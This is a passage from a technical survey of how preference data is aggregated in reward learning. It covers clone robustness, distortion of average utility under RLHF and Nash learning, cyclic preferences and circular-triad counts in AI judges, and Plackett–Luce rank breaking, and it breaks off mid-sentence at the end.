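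Voting theorists say that a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate does not change the outcome. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted this to reward learning, where copies are rarely exact and every score matters, not just the winner's. Their definition starts with any tolerance δ. A method is robust to approximate clones if there is some distance ε such that, whenever someone adds a new response within ε of an existing one, two things hold:

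- the new response and the one it resembles get scores within δ of each other;
- no existing response's score changes by more than δ.

The definition applies to data in which the observed win rates match those of the whole population, so sampling noise can't cause a failure.

The standard estimator, Bradley–Terry with a small penalty on large scores, does not meet this definition. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with three responses, X, Y and Z, and three groups that make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. X beats Y 64% of the time, Y beats Z 64% of the time, and Z beats X 55% of the time. Adding up each response's win rates gives 1.09 for X, 1.00 for Y and 0.91 for Z. Adding an exact copy of Z raises the total for X to 1.54 and the total for Y to 1.64, so Y now ranks first. Their population has a majority cycle, but the A, B, C example shows that copies can distort the scores without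 one.

Their remedy is to weight each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space, typically using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from text. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. They then multiply each pair's training loss by both responses' weights, and also weight the penalty on large scores.

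Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with candidates at three corners of a square, which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a fourth candidate very close to the third, the third's weight falls to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the third had alone, so the other two weights fall only slightly. Since similar responses also have similar win rates, the overall loss barely changes. The scores then follow a weighted average win rate, and the method provably meets the definition if people's opinions change smoothly across the space.

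Procaccia and colleagues tried both estimators on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard estimator's top-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted estimator's average scores stayed about the same. The experiment used one prompt and deliberately unbalanced data, and they say it does not show how often copies cause trouble in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas most responses in real datasets appear only once. They suggest grouping similar responses first.

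The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that instead of finding duplicates, the developer must now decide when two responses count as close. This can go wrong when a small change in wording matters a great deal, such as when two medical answers differ only in the dose. The method also does not settle whether A or B should lead. It stops extra versions of C from adding to B's advantage, but B still leads if C's share of the space is above one fifth.

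### How much average satisfaction training can lose

A ranking can change without leaving anyone much worse off, so it matters how bad the chosen response can be. This is hard to tell from comparisons, which record which response someone prefers but not how strongly. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with three trained policies. The first two earn 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and they succeed 30% and 70% of the time. The third reliably earns 0.85. The third has the highest average, but the second beats it in about 70% of comparisons. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the second policy first, and more data makes this incorrect ranking more certain.

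Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility a population could lose through preference training. In their model, each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response and compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means that people more reliably choose the response with higher utility. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in DPO.) Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that training could deliver as little as half of the achievable average utility. The bounds below all assume unlimited data.

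Some distortion is unavoidable if each person gives only one comparison. Suppose a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one response and nothing from the others, while the majority gets a tiny utility from every response except that one. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every pair splits 50:50. The minority's favourite has the highest average utility, because the logistic curve flattens out and a strong preference counts for less than its full size. No method can identify it from verdicts that look like coin flips. This gives a lower bound for every method of

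D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If people prefer their favourite response to their least favourite 99% of the time, β is 4.6 and D is 2.34.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this bound. It trains a model to be preferred at least half the time against any other model, rather than to maximise a score. RLHF, the standard method of fitting a reward model and then optimising against it, does worse. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF. The worst cases for large β are as follows.

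| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the reference model | between about β and β²/4 | about β/2 |
| Limited drift, responses drawn independently | can grow exponentially with β | about β/2 |
| Limited drift, pairs drawn with any frequencies | no upper bound | about β/2 |

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the model can produce. One example is a population with β = 4.6 and three possible answers: a popular one, a fallback and a niche one. For 95% of people, the popular answer has a utility of 1, the fallback 0.22 and the niche answer 0. The other 5% get a utility of 1 from the niche answer and 0 from the other two. The average utility is then 0.21 for the fallback and 0.05 for the niche answer. In a direct comparison between those two, about 70% of people would choose the fallback.

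Now suppose that the popular answer appears 100 times as often as each of the others in the comparison data. The fallback and the niche answer are then mostly compared with the popular answer, which the fallback beats 5.0% of the time and the niche answer 5.9%, because a few people strongly prefer it. The niche answer gets the higher score as a result. This would do no harm if the model could give the popular answer, which scores highest. But if the reference model almost never writes the popular answer, and the limit on drift keeps it rare, the outcome depends on how the other two are ranked, and training favors the niche answer even though the fallback is better. Gölz and colleagues note that comparing one answer this often has the same effect as adding many copies of it, which makes the example an extreme case of the near-copy problem.

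When the frequencies of pairs can be arbitrary, different responses can face different mixes of opponents, and the link to Borda scores no longer holds either. A developer might cause this just by choosing pairs adaptively to reduce noise. If people disagree, adaptive pairing also changes the scores that training converges to. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that shows new and highly ranked models more often.

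Nash learning avoids this bias because it uses a separate win rate for each pair. Comparing a pair more often makes its win rate more precise but doesn't change the value it converges to. Developers who keep a single score can get part of this benefit by weighting each comparison by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability. This gives each pair the influence it would have had if all pairs were compared equally often, but rarely sampled pairs add more noise.

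Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this correction in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, in a method that chooses pairs adaptively. The method compares a response the current policy is likely to give with a random alternative, and divides each verdict's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair. For m responses, the number of comparisons their theory requires grows with m − 1, compared with m(m − 1)/2 when all pairs are equally likely. With ten responses, these factors are 9 and 45.

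Their main aim was to protect groups within the population, because a good average can hide a bad result for some people. Their method can give different responses to different groups, and it achieves the bound D for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method, 1.12 when the coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning, so Nash learning did worse for that group than random serving. These losses are far smaller than the worst-case theory allows, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among possible responses to a prompt.

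### Is a compromise what developers want?

One could defend the Borda result in the A, B, C example because B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people like A least. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over the intense support of a narrow majority, which seems a reasonable aim for a model with many different users.

The rankings also give some evidence about strength of preference. The 40% who prefer B to A place C between them, while the 60% who prefer A to B rank the two next to each other. If everyone gets a utility of 1 from their top choice and 0.5 less with each step down, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.7, so B is the better choice. But this evidence can be misleading. If the majority gets 1 from A and only 0.1 from B, while the minority gets 1 from B, 0.9 from C and 0.8 from A, the rankings are the same but A averages 0.92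 and B averages 0.46.

This defence works best when the alternatives are distinct and chosen for a reason. Three paraphrases of C between B and A reveal no more about how strongly people feel than one does, yet they count three times in the Borda score. Uneven pairing weakens the defence further. If most comparisons are between A and B, standard training picks A, so the same method can yield either the compromise or the majority's favourite, depending on how pairs are sampled. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that, in RLHF generally, the best policy under the learned reward depends critically on sampling biases in the training data.

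A compromise can also be unfair to people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This helps the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the grant. Critics of Borda's rule also object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

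Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, the win totals would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A would win and B, the compromise candidate, would come last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range can show that people disagree about a response, which a single average hides. In their experiments with chatbot data, penalising responses with uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These responses often scored well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness. A developer who still wants one Borda-style score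 can at least choose the alternatives deliberately, merge or down-weight near-copies, and correct for how often each pair was compared.

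## Cyclic preferences and what training makes of them

A cycle such as A > B > C > A can come from disagreement between people, from a judge who uses different criteria for different pairs, or from noise, and the right response is different for each cause.

### Where cycles come from

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member's preferences are consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations with random shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of them had a majority cycle.

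*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) points out that a single judge can also produce a cycle if different features decide different pairs. Suppose a judge picks the more accurate answer when one is clearly more accurate, and the more readable answer otherwise. Answer A is the most readable and C the most accurate, with B in between on both. A beats B and B beats C on readability, because the answers in each pair are close in accuracy. But C is clearly more accurate than A, so C beats A.

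Noise alone can also produce a cycle. If a judge ranks the answers A > B > C but makes a mistake when comparing A and C, the three verdicts are A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Developers can tell these cases apart by repeating the comparisons. A cycle caused by noise disappears from the majority results as verdicts accumulate. A cycle caused by shifting criteria remains in a single judge's verdicts even after many repetitions. A cycle caused by disagreement between judges remains in the pooled verdicts but does not appear in any individual judge's verdicts.

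### Counting circular triads

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out in 1940 how to count cycles when a judge compares every pair once. They counted circular triads, which are sets of three candidates that form a cycle. This is enough to detect any inconsistency, because every longer cycle contains a circular triad. For n candidates (n now counts candidates, not comparisons), where a is the number of wins each candidate has,

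circular triads = n(n−1)(2n−1)/12 − ½ Σ a².

The formula works because in any three candidates that do not form a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. A candidate with *a* wins beats both others in *a*(*a*−1)/2 triples. Subtracting the sum of these counts over all candidates from the total number of triples leaves the number of circular ones. If four candidates have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, the formula gives 7 − 6 = 1, and the cycle is among the three candidates with one win each.

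Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistency, which is one minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triples to its maximum. It equals 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the most cyclic pattern possible.

A raw count of cycles is easy to misread because larger sets contain many more triples. If the judge flips a coin for each pair in a set of n items, all 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns of verdicts are equally likely, and only n! of them contain no cycles.

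| Candidates | Chance of no cycle | Average number of circular triads | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.022 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.00015 | 14 | 20 |

A coin-flipping judge therefore looks fully consistent more than a third of the time with four candidates and almost never with eight. Its average coefficient also falls, from 0.5 to 0.3, so a developer should not compare coefficients across sets of different sizes.

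Real judges do better than coin flips, so a more useful baseline is a judge who has a fixed ranking but sometimes errs. If the judge picks the better candidate in every pair with probability p, a triad is circular with probability p(1−p), which follows from a calculation in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026). A judge who is right 90% of the time would produce about five circular triads among eight candidates, even with no cyclic preferences.

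The comparison format can also make cycles impossible to see. A person who ranks a whole list, as InstructGPT's labellers did, cannot express one.

### Testing for more cycles than noise explains

To test whether there are more cycles than noise would produce, a developer can fit the Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, simulate the same comparisons many times from the fitted probabilities, and count the circular triads in each simulation. If the real count is higher than 95% of the simulated counts, noise around a single scale is an unlikely explanation. With only one verdict per pair, the fitted scores tend to be too far apart, which makes the simulated judge too consistent and can cause false alarms. Having the judge compare each pair several times, in both orders, reduces this risk.

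Repeated verdicts also allow a sharper test of whether preferences fit a single scale. Because odds multiply under Bradley–Terry, noise is as likely to produce the cycle A > B > C > A as its reverse, so a large imbalance between the two shows that the verdicts do not fit one. In Condorcet's population, if a different random person judges each pair, the two cycles have chances of 8/27 and 1/27.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) takes a related approach, splitting preferences into a part that score differences can explain and a cyclic remainder. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) reports that the Kendall–Smith test often misses real departures from a single scale because it checks only separate triads. A test that pools evidence from all comparisons detected them much more often.

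All these methods need closed loops of comparisons. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Rank?* how to estimate the coefficient when some pairs are missing at random, using only the triples in which the judge compared all three pairs. If the judge compares a random tenth of the pairs among 100 candidates, about 160 of the 161,700 triples are complete. A star or a chain has no complete triples, so neither design can reveal a cycle.

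Published intransitivity rates for AI judges often lack a noise baseline. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences about long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Judges with a fixed ranking would produce the same rates if they made random errors in 5%, 14% and 19% of comparisons. The amount of measured inconsistency also depends on how ties are treated. With four candidates, allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads from two to four, according to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017). *TrustJudge* (2025) therefore keeps a separate category for cases in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

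A judge that produces few cycles can still be unreliable. One that made up a new random ranking for each run would never produce a cycle within a run. Pokharel and colleagues had three language models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients. Llama's verdicts were the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. Some inconsistency is also harmless. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that add most to inconsistency scores often matter least for recovering the ranking, and that both effects depend on how close the two candidates are.

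### What a single score does with a cycle

Suppose a developer collects many judgments from Condorcet's population, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. If people compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

If the developer leaves out the C–A pair, the model can fit the two remaining win rates exactly. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69, so A scores 0.69 more than B, and B scores 0.69 more than C. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, but A actually wins only 33%. The developer can't detect this mistake from the training data, because the training loss is already as low as it can be.

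Which response wins depends entirely on the missing pair. Without the A–B pair the order is B > C > A, and without the B–C pair it is C > A > B. Each response comes first if the developer omits the comparison it would have lost. Smaller imbalances have the same effect in a weaker form:

| How often people compare C with A, relative to each other pair | Fitted order | Gap between neighbours | Predicted chance that A beats C |
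|---|---|---|---|
| Never | A > B > C | 0.69 | 80% |
| Half as often | A > B > C | 0.17 | 58% |
| Equally often | Tie | 0 | 50% |
| Twice as often | C > B > A | 0.13 | 43% |

The next stage of training can turn a modest gap in scores into near certainty. Training with the drift penalty weights each response by exp(r/β), where r is its score. With β = 0.1, a gap of ln 2 multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, and the odds of writing A rather than C by about a million. The trained model would almost always write A, although two thirds of people prefer C to A.

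When each prompt has only two responses, the data can't show a cycle within a single prompt, because a cycle needs at least three responses. Cycles can still affect the reward model through features that many responses share. If people prefer friendly answers to brief ones, brief ones to thorough ones, and thorough ones to friendly ones, the scores depend on how often each style is compared with each of the others.

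### Cycles in AI judges and leaderboards

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of cyclic preferences in AI judges, and it concerns the ranking of whole models. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions, ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. This star design cannot detect cycles. The study instead compared every pair among 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the main judge. It also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on selected sets of three models. The judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the study averaged the judge's stated probabilities.

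They measured cycles in two ways. The hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts about three models' answers contradict one another. For the soft measure, they used Bradley–Terry to predict each pair's win probability from those of the other two pairs. They then compared the predictions with the judge's actual probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, and averaged the results over the three pairs. The soft measure can detect a poor fit even when there is no cycle. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the actual figure was 72%.

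On the hard measure, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. Probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% are counted as ties in these figures, and many of the inconsistencies involve such ties. Without the tie rule, the rates were 0.25% and 2.9%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rates were 21–23% with the rule and at most 2% without it.

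Most of the strict cycles seem to come from position bias. GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 strict cycles for the closely matched models, and 22 of them were on instructions where swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one verdict. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17–44%, compared with choosing the order at random. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts less dependent on order but raised the number of strict cycles to 47. Allowing ties as well raised it to 92.

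When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. A cycle appeared when they used a single verdict for each comparison, with the responses in random order, which again points to noise and position bias. Even without a cycle in the average win rates, the ranking depended heavily on the baseline. They ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once, and only 20% of models kept the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of models held the same position in any two of these rankings.

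To address this, they compared every model with every other in a round robin and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. Spearman and Kendall correlations both measure agreement between two rankings, and Kendall's is based on how many pairs the rankings order differently.

| Method | Spearman | Kendall |
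|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for answer length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin, corrected for answer length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the last two Kendall figures correspond to 17 and 13 pairs in the wrong order. The round robin did better, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helped much more.

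A round robin needs many more comparisons as the number of models grows, so Xu and colleagues also designed Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, a method based on Swiss tournaments that needs fewer. It first compares a new model with a random opponent. It then refits the scores, compares the new model with the opponent whose score is closest, and repeats this until the new model has been compared with about log₂(M) of the M models already ranked. Adding a twentieth model takes five opponents instead of 19. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was almost the same as for the full round robin.

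Neither method removes cycles. A round robin ranks models by their average win rate, so the result depends on which models take part rather than on one baseline. The Swiss-style method also pairs models adaptively, which can bias the scores as described earlier. The loss in this experiment may have been small because cycles were rare at the level of whole models. Both judges are also old now.

### Can training find a Condorcet winner?

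In 2025 Liu and four colleagues published two results that seem to conflict. In the first, they proved that, without ties, some set of scores can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when there is no majority cycle. Those scores may still get the sizes of the majorities wrong. They also showed that if three or more labellers rank the responses at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

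If three labellers rank responses at random, their majority preferences among any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 responses, it is above 99%. With the same three labellers, the probability that there is a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

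Liu and colleagues extended both results to populations that favour some responses over others, provided that the responses' popularity weights stay within fixed limits. This assumption matters because, if a few responses are far better than the rest, a cycle may appear only with an enormous number of responses, and it may involve only poor ones. The theorem rules out a perfect fit but does not establish how harmful the errors are.

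The second result is more favourable to reward models. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt. If one response wins all its comparisons, Bradley–Terry training gives it the highest score, because no other response can have as many wins. The paper suggests that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite breaking several rules of voting theory.

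The theorem concerns the winner in the collected labels, which may differ from the population's winner. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank A > B > C and 40% rank B > C > A, so A is the Condorcet winner. If a different random person labels each pair, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%. Training therefore puts B first more often than A. The problem grows with the number of responses. If A beats each of eight rivals with 60% of the population, it wins all eight single-label comparisons less than 2% of the time.

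If one person ranks all the responses, the response that wins in the labels is that person's favourite. A reward model also combines labels from many similar prompts, so its training signal is closer to average win rates than to one label per pair. Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who can afford several labels per pair train on the majority verdict, which identifies the majority's winner if there are enough labellers. In a three-way cycle, that method also gives a tie.

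### Nash learning

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback to avoid forcing preferences onto a single scale. The developer first trains a preference model to predict how often people prefer one response to another. The model can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to compute this prediction from a separate score for each response. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that restricting the model to differences between scores reduces it to Bradley–Terry.

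The second stage treats training as a game between two language models, each trying to write the response that people prefer. The aim is a policy π, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible responses, that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

In practice, the model trains against versions of itself, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Without the penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. In Condorcet's three-way cycle, this lottery gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. Against an opponent that always writes A, it ties when it writes A, wins a third of the time with B and wins two thirds of the time with C, which averages to 50%. It also averages 50% against B and against C, so no opponent can beat it on average.

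The answer is less obvious when the majorities are unequal. Suppose 40% of people rank A > B > C, 40% rank C > A > B, and 20% rank B > C > A. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60%, and C beats A 60%. A has the highest average win rate, so a single score puts A first if it is fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair. Nash learning gives A a probability of 20%, B 20%, and C 60%.

If A beat B only 60% of the time, each of the three responses would get a third of the probability, so A's stronger result against B has reduced A's own share. That stronger result makes B a weaker choice, and since C loses only to B, C becomes a safer choice. This violates monotonicity, the principle that a response should never lose probability by becoming more popular. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure among the method's drawbacks.

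Liu and colleagues see the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. But they prove that, without ties or a drift penalty, the policy mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other responses, Nash learning always produces A, and a shift of two percentage points would make it always produce B. Kim and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same problem. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the solution, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original.

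Nash learning also takes more compute. Scoring eight responses takes eight runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 28 runs of a preference model, or 56 to check each pair in both orders. The estimates are also noisier, because without a common scale the preference model can't combine indirect comparisons with direct ones as Bradley–Terry does, although it can still learn from similar texts. With too little data, it may learn cycles that come only from noise, and the policy would then mix responses for no good reason.

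Finding the best policy against every possible opponent is also harder than maximising a fixed score. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that needs neither a separate preference model nor an exact solution of the game at each step. Results so far are promising but limited. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, on a summarisation task, one version of Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. Cycles may not explain the higher win rate, since a preference model can also capture other patterns that Bradley–Terry misses.

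For developers who mainly want to represent a divided population, Kim and colleagues suggest a different target, in which each response's probability roughly matches the share of people who like it best. Pairwise win rates do not fully determine these shares, because different populations can produce the same rates. Their method therefore finds which shares are consistent with the data and chooses a policy that reflects them.

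## Turning a larger set of responses into training pairs

Bradley–Terry training and DPO both need pairs, but developers often have more than two responses to a prompt. They can ask a judge to rank all the responses and then split the ranking into pairs, or have the judge pick the best response and pair it with one of the others. Both methods get more information from each prompt, but they also affect which scores the model learns.

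### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response. If a response has score r, let w = exp(r). At each step, the chance of picking a response is its w divided by the total w of the responses still available. For three responses,

P(A > B > C) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B / (w_B + w_C).

If the values of w are 4, 2 and 1, this is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

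Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give an equivalent description. The judge forms one noisy impression of each response, equal to its score plus a random error, and sorts the responses by these impressions. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that A then ranks above B with probability w_A / (w_A + w_B), so every pair within a ranking follows Bradley–Terry. In the example, A beats B two times in three, whether or not C is on the list.

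In *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, Wurth et al. (2026) point out that using whole rankings requires an assumption about how a ranking comes about. They note that Plackett–Luce relies on Luce's axiom, which says that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. This is the model's main assumption.

### How much a ranking is worth

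InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of K responses into all K(K−1)/2 pairs and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair. These pairs are not independent, because the judge's impression of a response affects every pair that contains it.

If three responses A, B and C are equally good, A beats both of the others in a third of rankings, but it would do so only a quarter of the time if each pair were judged independently. Once a ranking places A above B and B above C, the pair A–C adds no new information.

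The table shows how many separate pairwise verdicts, spread evenly over all pairs, are needed to estimate the score differences as precisely as one ranking does. The figures follow from the two models, assuming that all the responses are equally good and the judge ranks them many times.

| Responses (K) | Pairs after splitting | Ranking used whole | Ranking split into pairs | Judge names only the best |
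|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

A ranking of nine therefore yields 36 pairs but only about as much information as 11 independent verdicts. A developer who treats the pairs as independent will underestimate the variance of the scores by a factor of (K+1)/3 for a ranking of K responses, or 3.3 for a ranking of nine. According to the table, a ranking of nine also carries about three times as much information as a ranking of four, which matters when weighting rankings of different lengths. Counting every pair equally gives the longer ranking six times the weight, while averaging the loss within each prompt gives both rankings the same weight.

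Under Plackett–Luce, two pairs from one ranking are independent only if they share no response. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) therefore relies on such pairs to prove guarantees for a statistical test on rankings. A ranking of nine responses yields only four of these pairs. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the same property to get K/2 independent comparisons from one query of K items, by putting several copies of the same two items on the list. The paper warns that this independence may be an artefact of the model, since a person is unlikely to judge each pair of copies afresh.

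In theory, using the whole ranking is slightly better than splitting it into pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that both methods recover the true scores if judges follow the Plackett–Luce model and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Its error bound gets worse as K grows for whole rankings but not for split ones, which the paper attributes to a loose proof. With enough data, using the whole ranking gives more precise estimates. In the table, splitting loses about 6% of the information at K = 4 and 12% at K = 9.

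*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that when judges pick only the best item in a set, finding a nearly best item overall takes about as many queries with large sets as with pairs. Larger sets of responses help only if judges also rank the runners-up.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two methods on three simulated robot-arm tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five camera images by how far the robot had got with its task. In each task, Plackett–Luce matched or beat the other methods, including ordinary pairs, with at least one ranking size. But the best size varied, and a developer would not know it in advance. Splitting the same rankings was also competitive. The paper cites earlier work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting was faster and gave better results in practice, even though longer rankings help in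 theory.

### Which pairs a developer can keep

Splitting gives unbiased scores if the developer keeps every pair and weights them equally. Many other ways of selecting pairs give biased scores. For the responses with w = 4, 2 and 1, the next table shows what the odds in a reward model's training data would be with unlimited rankings.

| Pairs kept | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
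| All three | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Best against each of the others | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Neighbours in the ranking only | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Best against worst only | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| Each of the others against the worst | 2.7 | 2.1 | 5.8 |

Keeping only the best and worst responses exaggerates the differences between responses, because two responses are more likely to be ranked first and last when the judge's errors push them apart. It also exaggerates some differences more than others, so the gap between responses A and B can look larger than the gap between B and C even when the two gaps are equal.

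Khetan and Oh describe the general rule, which earlier researchers had proved. A developer who pairs a response with one ranked below it must pair it with all the responses ranked below it, and weight those pairs equally. Pairing the best response with one of the others at random satisfies this rule on average, so it also gives the correct odds.

As the last row of the table shows, a judge who names only the best response provides usable pairs, but a judge who names only the worst does not, because Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top down. The same problem affects ratings with ties. Suppose a judge puts A first, then B, C and D in no particular order, then E, then F. Splitting this ranking into every pair it implies leaves an error that no amount of data removes. The consistent method takes each response whose exact position is known and pairs it with every response below it. Here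 it pairs A with the other five and E with F, and drops pairs such as B–E.

These biases are relative to Plackett–Luce. If real judges follow some other pattern, even the full set of pairs may not give the right scores.

### Building a ranking from pairwise answers

A developer can also get a partial ranking by asking only pairwise questions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with clips of robots, choosing the pairs so that the answers could be combined. Ordinary pairwise training uses two new clips for every question. Their "sequential" method instead compares each new clip with the one before it, and their "root" method compares it with the best clip so far. If B beats A and C then beats B, the software adds C over A to the training data without asking.

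The sequential method yields an average of 1.39 pairs per answer. The root method approaches two pairs per answer as the series gets longer, but a series of ten clips yields only about 14 pairs from nine answers. Compared with ordinary pairs, the root method raised the average reward by 29.0% on simulated movement tasks and the success rate by 25.0% on object-handling tasks.

The added pairs depend on one another, as pairs split from a ranking do. Hwang and colleagues prove that the reward model's error still shrinks with more data, but slightly more slowly than it would with independent pairs. They also assume that preferences have no cycles and that the judge always prefers the clip with the higher reward. Mistakes could be harmful with the root method, because a weak clip that wrongly beats the current best is also counted as beating everything ranked below that best clip. However, they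 report improvements in additional experiments with real people.

### What best-of-N pairs teach

When responses are easy to generate, a developer can sample N and keep one pair. The chosen response is the best of the pool, and the rejected one is either the worst or a random one of the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs. It assumes that each response has a true quality and that the judge always identifies the best one. The "base distribution" is whatever the developer samples from, usually a language model's responses to the prompt.

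The answer is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh draw from the base distribution rather than one of the N. The chosen and rejected responses are then independent, so the score is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, as in the team's earlier paper:

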